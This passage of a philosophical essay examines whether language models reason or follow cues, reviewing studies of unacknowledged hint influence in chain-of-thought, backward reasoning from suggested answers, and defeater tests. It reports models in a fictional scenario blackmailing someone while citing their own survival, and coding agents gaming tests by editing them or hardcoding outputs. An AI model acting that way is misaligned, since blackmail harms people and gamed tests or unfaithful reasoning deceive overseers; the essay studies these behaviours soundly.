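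He proposes two measures of how closely a model follows logic. The first compares the model's probabilities before and after a change to the text that preserves its logic. It uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two probabilities of any set of outcomes. The second is how far the model's probability for a conclusion falls below 1 when the text contains the premises. The first could also measure reliance on a cue. Suppose a model gives a film review a 0.9 probability of being positive, and 0.6 after someone replaces one actor's name with another. With only two possible answers, the distance is 0.3, and we can report it without deciding whether the name was a reason for the model's answer.

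Højer's description of transformers is correct, but it doesn't show that they can't reason. Any machine whose next step depends only on its current state fits the same kind of description, including a program that proves theorems by strictly logical rules. The lack of a guarantee that transformers will follow the rules of logic doesn't settle the question either, since people also break those rules. Højer cites experiments in which models failed simple reasoning tasks, but they date from 2024 and 2025 and are weak evidence about later models.

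Højer would prefer researchers to say that language models perform "inference", in the statistical sense of generalising from a sample. In machine learning this usually means making a prediction, so the wolf classifier makes an inference every time it labels a picture. This does not bear on the taking condition, because such a prediction doesn't require anyone to take anything as support.

In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) focus on abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it, such as from a wet lawn to rain. If we ask a language model why a car won't start on a cold morning, it may suggest a weak battery or thick oil and then say that the battery is more likely. Floridi and colleagues argue that although this looks like weighing explanations, the model reproduces the form of such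 answers from its training texts, where people had done the weighing. We infer fire from smoke, whereas the model outputs "fire" because the words "smoke" and "fire" often occur together as cause and effect.

If Floridi and colleagues are right, a language model outputs "fire" after "smoke" much as the classifier outputs "wolf" when there is snow. Smoke is good evidence of fire and snow is poor evidence of a wolf, but that difference doesn't tell us whether either system infers its answer. A model could correctly associate smoke with fire without making an inference, and a person could wrongly infer a wolf from snow. So we can't tell whether a model reasons just from whether it uses relevant features or a shortcut.

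How the link between "smoke" and "fire" arose doesn't settle whether the step is an association either. People also learn that smoke means fire by finding the two together and by being told. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's test would be more informative. If the text says that the smoke comes from a machine on a stage, a mere association between the words should still favour "fire". If the model gives up "fire" without any change to its weights, it is responding to a defeater. Floridi and colleagues partly anticipate this when they grant that models can generalise to some extent, which they prefer to call statistical inference. They also stress that slight changes to a problem can make models fail.

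Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, defend the opposite view. They discuss reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers first train these models on worked solutions written by people, then reward them for solutions that people prefer or that a program can check. The trained model imitates someone thinking out loud, and it can use its earlier steps to correct itself. Kempt and Lavie understand reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity, and they think this can be purely a matter of behaviour. They point out that people also use heuristics and shortcuts they learned without fully grasping the principles behind them.

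They are right that reasoning doesn't always require understanding. A child who does long division by rote is still working out the answer. But their "shortcuts" include any quick method someone has learned, whether or not it relies on a cue. Long division works for every pair of numbers because it follows the structure of the problem. The child would be relying on a cue if she instead chose the even one of two options because she had noticed that the answers in her textbook were always even.

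Kempt and Lavie probably wouldn't count the wolf classifier as a reasoner either, since it doesn't work through steps or learn from its own output. But a finding they report is a problem for their view. On one task, a model that failed when it answered immediately did just as well with meaningless filler tokens as with written steps. Højer mentions a similar result, in which nonsensical steps still improved performance on certain tasks. If reasoning consists in imitating someone who thinks out loud, the model with the filler solved the problem without reasoning. It seems more plausible that part of the problem-solving takes place in the activations, in which case we can't tell from the written behaviour whether a cue or a good reason produced the answer.

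### Acting for reasons by degrees

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung avoids a simple choice between reasoners and mere mechanisms. He describes agency along five dimensions, and a system can do well on some and badly on others: goal-directedness, autonomy, the ability to affect the world without help, planning, and the ability to act for reasons. A chess program has goals in a minimal sense that Dung takes from Dennett. The wolf classifier is more like a pocket calculator, which has no such goals because there is no state that it seeks out or maintains.

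Dung sets a higher bar for acting for reasons than for having goals. Butlin argues that some reinforcement learning systems act for reasons, because they represent what their actions will lead to and how valuable the results are. Dung thinks this shows only a high degree of goal-directedness. Otherwise the representations in our brains that control our muscles might count as our reasons, although we can't reflect on them. He proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons as reasons, and endorse or revise them as a result. He takes his conditions for belief from Albert Newen and Tobias Starzak. A belief has to combine with other states, have some internal structure, and change in response to new evidence.

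The snow state in the wolf classifier hardly meets any of these conditions. It combines with other numbers only in a sum, it has no parts that stand for an object and its properties, and it is insensitive to evidence about huskies. Hans might have had beliefs in this sense, but nothing in Pfungst's experiments suggests that he could reflect on them. States can combine with others to varying degrees, so a larger network might have a state about the cue that is closer to a belief than the snow state is, but still not fully one.

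Dung claims only that beliefs and reflection are together sufficient for acting for reasons, and leaves open whether they are necessary. Smithies's example of a toddler suggests that reflection isn't necessary, at least for beliefs, since she has a reason to think that her father is home but can't reflect on it. If reflection is necessary, however, no image classifier has the cue as its reason, and a cue could be a reason only for a system that can consider whether the cue supports the answer and stop relying on it if it doesn't.

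## Does the answer change when a language model can read, state and reject the cue?

Unlike the wolf classifier, a language model accepts text, so a cue can be a sentence in the prompt, and a second sentence can tell the model that the first is worthless. Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and the cue may appear there. Researchers can use both the second sentence and the written reasoning to find out whether a cue works as a reason.

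### Hints in the prompt

In the usual experiment, a model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If it switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and researchers can check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. Turpin and colleagues ran an early version in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they found that features such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert influenced models' answers without appearing in their explanations. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two models that write long reasoning. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

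Young tested similar hints on twelve open-weight models, using 498 questions. A hint counted as influential if the model gave the hinted answer with it and a different answer without it. Depending on the model, this happened in 20.2% to 44.6% of runs on average. The models acknowledged the influence in 69.7% of those cases overall, but the rate was 39.7% for one model and 89.9% for another, and it also varied with the hint.

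| What the hint told the model about the wrong answer | Answers changed | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself chose it in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A tag in the question's data gives it as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

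These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of influential hints in Young's study, nearly twice the rate Chen and colleagues found, and Young thinks this is partly because his hints were more explicit. The rate also depends on what counts as an acknowledgement. For the table, another language model judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A looser method, which accepted phrases such as "the professor believes", raised the rate for the professor's hint from 53.9% to 97.3%. So the models usually mentioned the professor but often didn't give his opinion as a reason for their answer.

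The written reasoning is therefore only evidence about which consideration produced the answer. A model can mention a hint that made no difference or leave out one that did. Leaving a hint out also doesn't show that it wasn't a reason, since people can base a belief on something they are unaware of. Young also reports Cornish and Rogers's study of logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If that is right, whether a model mentions a hint depends on more than whether it used the hint.

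Some hints also aren't cues in the sense that snow is. Professors are often right, so a professor's opinion is some evidence for an answer, even though the researchers deliberately chose wrong hints. A model that defers to that opinion isn't obviously taking a shortcut.

### Between the hint and the answer

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied how a hint affects a model's answer when the reasoning never mentions it. They gave a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They picked 40 questions on which the hint raised the chance of that answer by at least ten percentage points. For each, they picked a piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the professor. Then they deleted the hint from the prompt and had the model continue from the first sentence of that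 reasoning 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.

The more of the reasoning the model received, the more often it gave the hinted answer, even though the hint had been removed. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for it. The word "Wait", which these models often write when they start to reconsider, appeared 30% less often in reasoning written with a hint. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint biases many small decisions, such as which fact to recall and whether to recheck a step.

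This is a better candidate for strict deviance than anything in the image classifiers. The professor's opinion favours the answer and helps to cause it, but seems to do so by making the model less inclined to question its own steps. This is similar to a student being so eager to agree with her teacher that she stops checking her work. The comparison is not conclusive, because someone who trusts a professor might reasonably check less, and then the opinion would be causing the answer in a normal way.

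*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that 58% of responses to 100 questions contained a step that was consequential for the answer when there was no cue, but only 15% did when there was one. This also fits an influence spread over many steps. If the cue stays in the prompt and affects everything the model writes, changing one step will seldom undo its effect.

Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, looked for a hint's influence inside three models. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict at the end of the hint whether the hint would shift the model's answer. When the probes detected an influence, Llama 3.1 8B acknowledged it in 28.6% of cases and Gemma 2 9B in 23.1%. The probes were right 83% to 91% of the time on new examples, so some apparent omissions may be probe errors.

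Hong and colleagues then rewarded the models for reasoning that agreed with the probe. On the hint questions, the models learned to report the influence of hints more accurately, but the hints influenced them as much as before. Evidently, a hint's influence did not depend on whether the reasoning mentioned it.

### Working backwards and working by rules of thumb

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied in more detail how a suggested answer influenced Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they gave the model a problem that involved multiplying the cosine of a large number by 5. The model could not work out the cosine, but the prompt mentioned that the user had got 4 as the final answer. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8. By tracing which internal features contributed to this number, the researchers found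 that the model had worked backwards from 4 to a number that gives 4 when multiplied by 5.

The written reasoning uses 0.8 to support 4, but the model had worked backward from 4 to get 0.8, so the written premise was not the reason for the conclusion. The model used what the suggestion implied, since a mere association with the "4" in the prompt would not have required dividing by 5. But the suggested answer worked more like a target for the reasoning, and the model did not treat it as evidence about the cosine.

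A model's arithmetic can differ from what it writes even when nobody suggests an answer. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found that language models solve short arithmetic problems with many neurons that each follow a crude rule, such as favouring results in a certain range. No single neuron calculates the answer, but together the rules usually produce it. These heuristics make crude use of core features, because the range a result must fall in bears on what the result is, so they aren't shortcuts in the sense that the snow rule is. They also don't depend on a cue.

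Hong and colleagues tested whether models use the steps they write. They asked models to multiply two-digit numbers by writing out two partial products and adding them. For 23 × 47, the partial products are 161 and 920, which add up to 1,081. The researchers then changed one partial product by up to nine and let the model continue. If 161 becomes 165, a model that adds the numbers on the page will write 1,085, while a model that recalls the answer will still write 1,081. A probe trained on these outcomes could tell the two cases apart.

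In 23.6% of Qwen3-8B's answers and 15.8% of Gemma's, the written steps were consistent, but the probe indicated that the model had recalled the answer, so the partial products were idle reasons. Llama more often had the opposite problem. In 26.2% of its answers, it used the partial products internally but wrote down a wrong sum. When Hong and colleagues rewarded agreement between the probe and the text on this task, the models began to calculate the way their written steps described, so idle reasons became operative.

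### Telling the model that the cue is worthless

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum test whether a step is an inference by asking whether it responds to defeaters. We can apply this test to a hint by telling the model that the hint is worthless. If the hint then stops affecting the answer, it was behaving like a reason, because it affected the answer only while it seemed to support it. If the effect stays the same, the hint was behaving more like an association. People don't pass this test perfectly either. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a 1951 experiment by Hovland and Weiss, who found that people discounted an untrustworthy source at first, but less so as time passed.

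Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, worked out how large the effect of a hint should be. They told two small models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, that a predictor had chosen a certain answer to a question with four options. They also said how often the predictor was right, and that it otherwise chose at random among the three wrong answers. Suppose it is right with probability r. If the answer it names is correct, it names that answer with probability r. If another answer is correct, it names this one with probability (1 − r) ÷ 3. Hearing the prediction should therefore multiply the odds of the named answer by

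3r ÷ (1 − r)

A prediction that is 25% accurate is uninformative, so it should leave the odds of the answer it names unchanged. At 50% accuracy it should triple those odds, and below 25% it should lower them. Guo and colleagues measured shifts as the natural logarithm of the factor by which the odds changed, so an uninformative prediction should produce a shift of zero.

| Stated accuracy | Correct shift | Gemma's average shift | Qwen's average shift |
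|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Rules the answer out | 1.72 | 2.00 |
| 5% | −1.85 | 1.52 | 2.53 |
| 25% | 0 | 1.59 | 2.70 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 1.61 | 2.89 |
| 95% | 4.04 | 1.91 | 3.99 |
| 100% | Makes the answer certain | 2.10 | 4.41 |

Both models moved strongly towards the named answer even when the predictor was no better than chance. A shift of 2.70 would take an answer from a probability of 50% to 94%. As the stated accuracy rose from 5% to 95%, the shift grew by 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma, but it should have grown by 5.89. On this measure, the hint worked partly as a reason in Qwen and hardly at all as one in Gemma.

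When the prompt said that a professor thought the answer was *not* the named one, both models moved away from the named answer, by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma, so they were not simply favouring any answer the prompt mentioned. They responded to what the hint said about the answer but were mostly unaffected by what the prompt said about the source.

Describing the source in words worked better than giving a percentage. A hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" produced an average shift of only 0.44 in both models, compared with more than 3 for a professor and more than 2 for the user's dog. The shift varied a lot between questions. In their written reasoning, the models sometimes rejected the suggestion because of the malicious intent and sometimes took it for an instruction to choose that answer. The dog's hint had a surprisingly large effect, and Qwen once wrote, "I must trust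 the Dog's intuition." When Guo and colleagues presented a professor's hint as part of a web page and added a warning not to rely on it, Qwen's shift fell from 3.67 to 1.71. Gemma's fell by about 1.5 but remained positive.

Much larger models don't all behave like this. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) gave four models the same wrong answer as a hint and varied the stated reliability of its source. The table shows how often a model that had answered correctly without the hint switched to the wrong answer.

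| Model | Source right 20% of the time | Source right 50% of the time | Source right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

The hint worked very much like a reason for Gemma, and Claude showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Qwen switched about a quarter of the time whatever the prompt said about the source, so the hint failed the defeater test. GPT-5.4 rarely followed the hint, so a defeater had little effect to remove. Ravikiran and Vohra did not measure how often the models would have switched to the same wrong answer without any hint, and the smallest percentages may be no higher than that baseline rate.

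A source that is right 20% of the time does better than chance if the question has more than five options, so this is a less clear defeater than Guo and colleagues' 25%. The models in this study also answered without writing out any reasoning, whereas the smaller ones reasoned first, so it is hard to say whether the large Gemma did better than the small one because of its size.

Other experiments on sources have mixed results. *Hearsay or Fact?* cites Ashkinaze and colleagues, who found that models distinguish reliable from unreliable sources at close to chance and rely about twice as much on a source's popularity. It also cites Schuster and colleagues, who found that models prefer institutions to individuals and social media, but that this preference reverses when a less credible source repeats its claim several times. Repetition adds no support, so its effect looks like association. According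 to *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), models' stated confidence did not differ significantly between reliable and unreliable evidence, even though the unreliable evidence helped them reach correct answers.

Passing the defeater test doesn't prove that the hint was a reason. A model might have learned to ignore whatever comes with a word like "unreliable", just as it might have learned to follow whatever comes with "professor". This is less plausible for Gemma-4-31B, whose switching rose in steps as the stated reliability rose. No single word could account for that, although a model could have learned to associate larger numbers with more trust. A better test would use a defeater that requires some inference, such as a remark that the professor was answering a different question.

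Failing the test doesn't prove association either, since a person can go on believing something for a bad reason after hearing why it is bad. But the more kinds of defeaters that leave an effect unchanged, the less the model's answer depends on whether the cue supports it.

### Correct premises that work in the wrong way

Written reasoning also lets a model be deviant in a way that no image classifier could be. Suppose a prompt gives a sound argument that the gardener committed the murder, since the butler was in Paris that night. The model answers "the gardener", but only because the gardener was the last person mentioned. The premises are true, support the answer and cause it, but they cause it through word order rather than meaning. If the same argument had ended with the butler's alibi, the model would have answered "the butler".

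*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) gives some evidence that this happens. Researchers often test whether a model uses its reasoning by corrupting a step and seeing whether the answer changes. The paper concludes that the answer often changes because the reasoning contains an explicit answer, which the model picks up. An answer that changes with the reasoning may therefore depend on one word or number in it, and not on the argument that leads there.

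In chemistry, a model's answer seems to depend on its reasoning as a whole, but only a little on the particular claims in it. *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (2026) describes experiments on Chem-R, a model that translates between descriptions and structures of molecules. Its reasoning contains claims about functional groups, the clusters of atoms that largely determine how a molecule reacts. Replacing these claims with false ones turned only 7% of correct answers into wrong ones, not much more than the 2.3% after rewording with synonyms. Swapping the entire reasoning for another text changed about 30% of the correct answers.

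*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports a similar experiment, in which researchers replaced one selected step with text of the same length from another problem. This did little harm on most benchmarks, but accuracy fell by almost nine percentage points on PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems whose steps depend closely on one another. Whether a written step affects the answer therefore seems to depend partly on whether the model can solve the problem without it.

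A model that gives the right answer after a corrupted step in its reasoning may have understood the step and corrected it rather than ignored it, as a careful reader might correct a mistake in a proof. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models often recovered the right answer from corrupted reasoning even after the researchers had deleted the question. The models had only the corrupted text to work from, so they can't have ignored it and solved the problem again from the beginning.

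Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into the reasoning of models that were about to blackmail someone in a fictional scenario. Sentences that the researchers had written, or had taken from other reasoning, had little effect. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases the blackmail stopped altogether. An artificial edit can fail because it doesn't fit what comes before it, so studies that insert such edits may underestimate how much the content of the reasoning matters.

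In the same study, one stated reason that looks like a motive for blackmail had little effect on the decision. The models sometimes wrote that their own survival took precedence over ethics, but when the researchers removed such sentences and regenerated the rest of the reasoning until nothing similar reappeared, the decision hardly changed. Sentences in which the model planned what to do had more effect.

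A language model can reach a correct answer from wrong premises. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that on the hardest grade-school mathematics problems, 31.6% of correct answers came with invalid reasoning. In more than half of these cases, the form and arithmetic were correct, and the only errors were about which quantities in the problem depended on which. Models trained on reasoning with a tenth of the words in certain sentences shuffled were nearly as accurate as models trained on the original text, although none of the reasoning they produced was valid. The paper adds that invalid text doesn't rule out useful reasoning inside the model. The answer might therefore have a good reason that the text doesn't show.

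To show that a correct argument brings about its conclusion deviantly, researchers would need two kinds of edit. The answer should change when they reword or reorder the premises without changing what they say, and it should stay the same when they change what the premises say but keep the surface feature, such as the last name mentioned. In the chemistry experiment, most answers stayed the same whether researchers changed the claims or only reworded them, which suggests the reasoning was idle rather than deviant. The result about explicit answers comes closer to showing deviance. But a model that copies a conclusion its reasoning has already reached is doing something ordinary, like a person copying the last line of her calculation onto an answer sheet. The copying would be deviant only if the written conclusion had no proper connection to the premises before it.

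### Agents that game a test

A model that follows Young's hint about the automatic grader might take the grader's expected answer as evidence of what is correct, or it might give that answer to get the mark. To distinguish these, we could tell the model that the grader's answer key is reliable but that nobody will grade this question. If the model still gives the expected answer, it was probably treating the key as evidence, and if it returns to its own answer, it was probably responding to the mark.

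The same question arises for agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps. Developers have caught coding agents passing tests without solving the problem, by changing the tests or writing the expected outputs into their code. The agents' written reasoning may not show why they do this. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found that when reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more often, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

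*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) proposes a definition of intention that does not depend on what an agent writes. Roughly, an agent acts to bring about an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for it, provided that action also guaranteed the outcome. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as a side effect. If he were sure to get the money anyway, he would no longer want to burn down the garage, so he did it for the money. If the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to burn down the garage, so he did not do it to destroy the car.

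To apply this to a gaming agent, we ask whether it would be indifferent between gaming and honest work if both were certain to pass the tests. If so, its reason for gaming was to pass the tests. Suppose the agent values a pass at 1 and a failure at 0. Gaming always passes, so it is worth 1, while honest work passes 60% of the time, so it is worth 0.6. If honest work were certain to pass, it would be worth 1 too, and the agent would have no reason to prefer gaming.

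Ward and colleagues also allow an agent to have several reasons at once. If the effort of honest work lowers its value to the agent by 0.2, a guaranteed pass makes honest work worth 0.8, which is still less than gaming. Saving the effort without guaranteeing the pass makes it worth 0.6. Honest work is worth 1 only with both changes, so the agent gamed the test both to pass and to save effort. By contrast, an agent that cares about working software prefers honest work even though gaming is certain to pass, so passing the tests can't be all it wants.

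We don't usually know what an agent values, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, in which we fix an outcome in advance and see whether the agent changes what it does. They apply this to CoinRun, a video game where the player has to collect a coin. Some agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right end. When researchers placed the coin directly in front of such an agent, it still went to the end of the level, so it had not been going there for the coin. Other agents, which trained on levels with coins in various places, took the coin and no longer headed for the end. The first agents had learned a shortcut, because the coin only happened to be at the end of their training levels. But the shortcut also seems to have given them a goal, which the wolf classifier never had.

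Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural version gives the same verdicts as the original definition if the agent chooses the best option however we change its situation, and changes its behaviour only when doing so is strictly better for it. Real systems meet these conditions only approximately. The proof also doesn't cover whether an intervention changes more than the outcome we meant to fix. In one of their own examples, GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the behavioural test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text so that the user would know how to make explosives. More likely, the added sentence made the request look dangerous.

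The same problem would affect a test for gaming. If we told a coding agent that its tests would pass whatever it did, it might conclude that someone was checking its honesty and behave well for that reason. A safer method would be to change the test software so that honest attempts pass, let the agent discover this from repeated results, and see whether it stops gaming.

If passing was the agent's reason, the gaming isn't deviant in the strict sense. The agent wanted to pass and chose an effective way to do it, as Hans did when he stopped tapping so that he would get a carrot. The problem is that the developers used the tests as a proxy for something they wanted and the agent didn't. The definition wouldn't detect deviance anyway, because it identifies the outcome for which an agent made a choice and ignores how the choice led to that outcome. Suppose a coding agent tries to repair a fault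 but makes a mistake in a command and deletes the failing test instead. It ran the command in order to pass, and it does pass, but only by the kind of luck that gave Fred the right answer to question 45.
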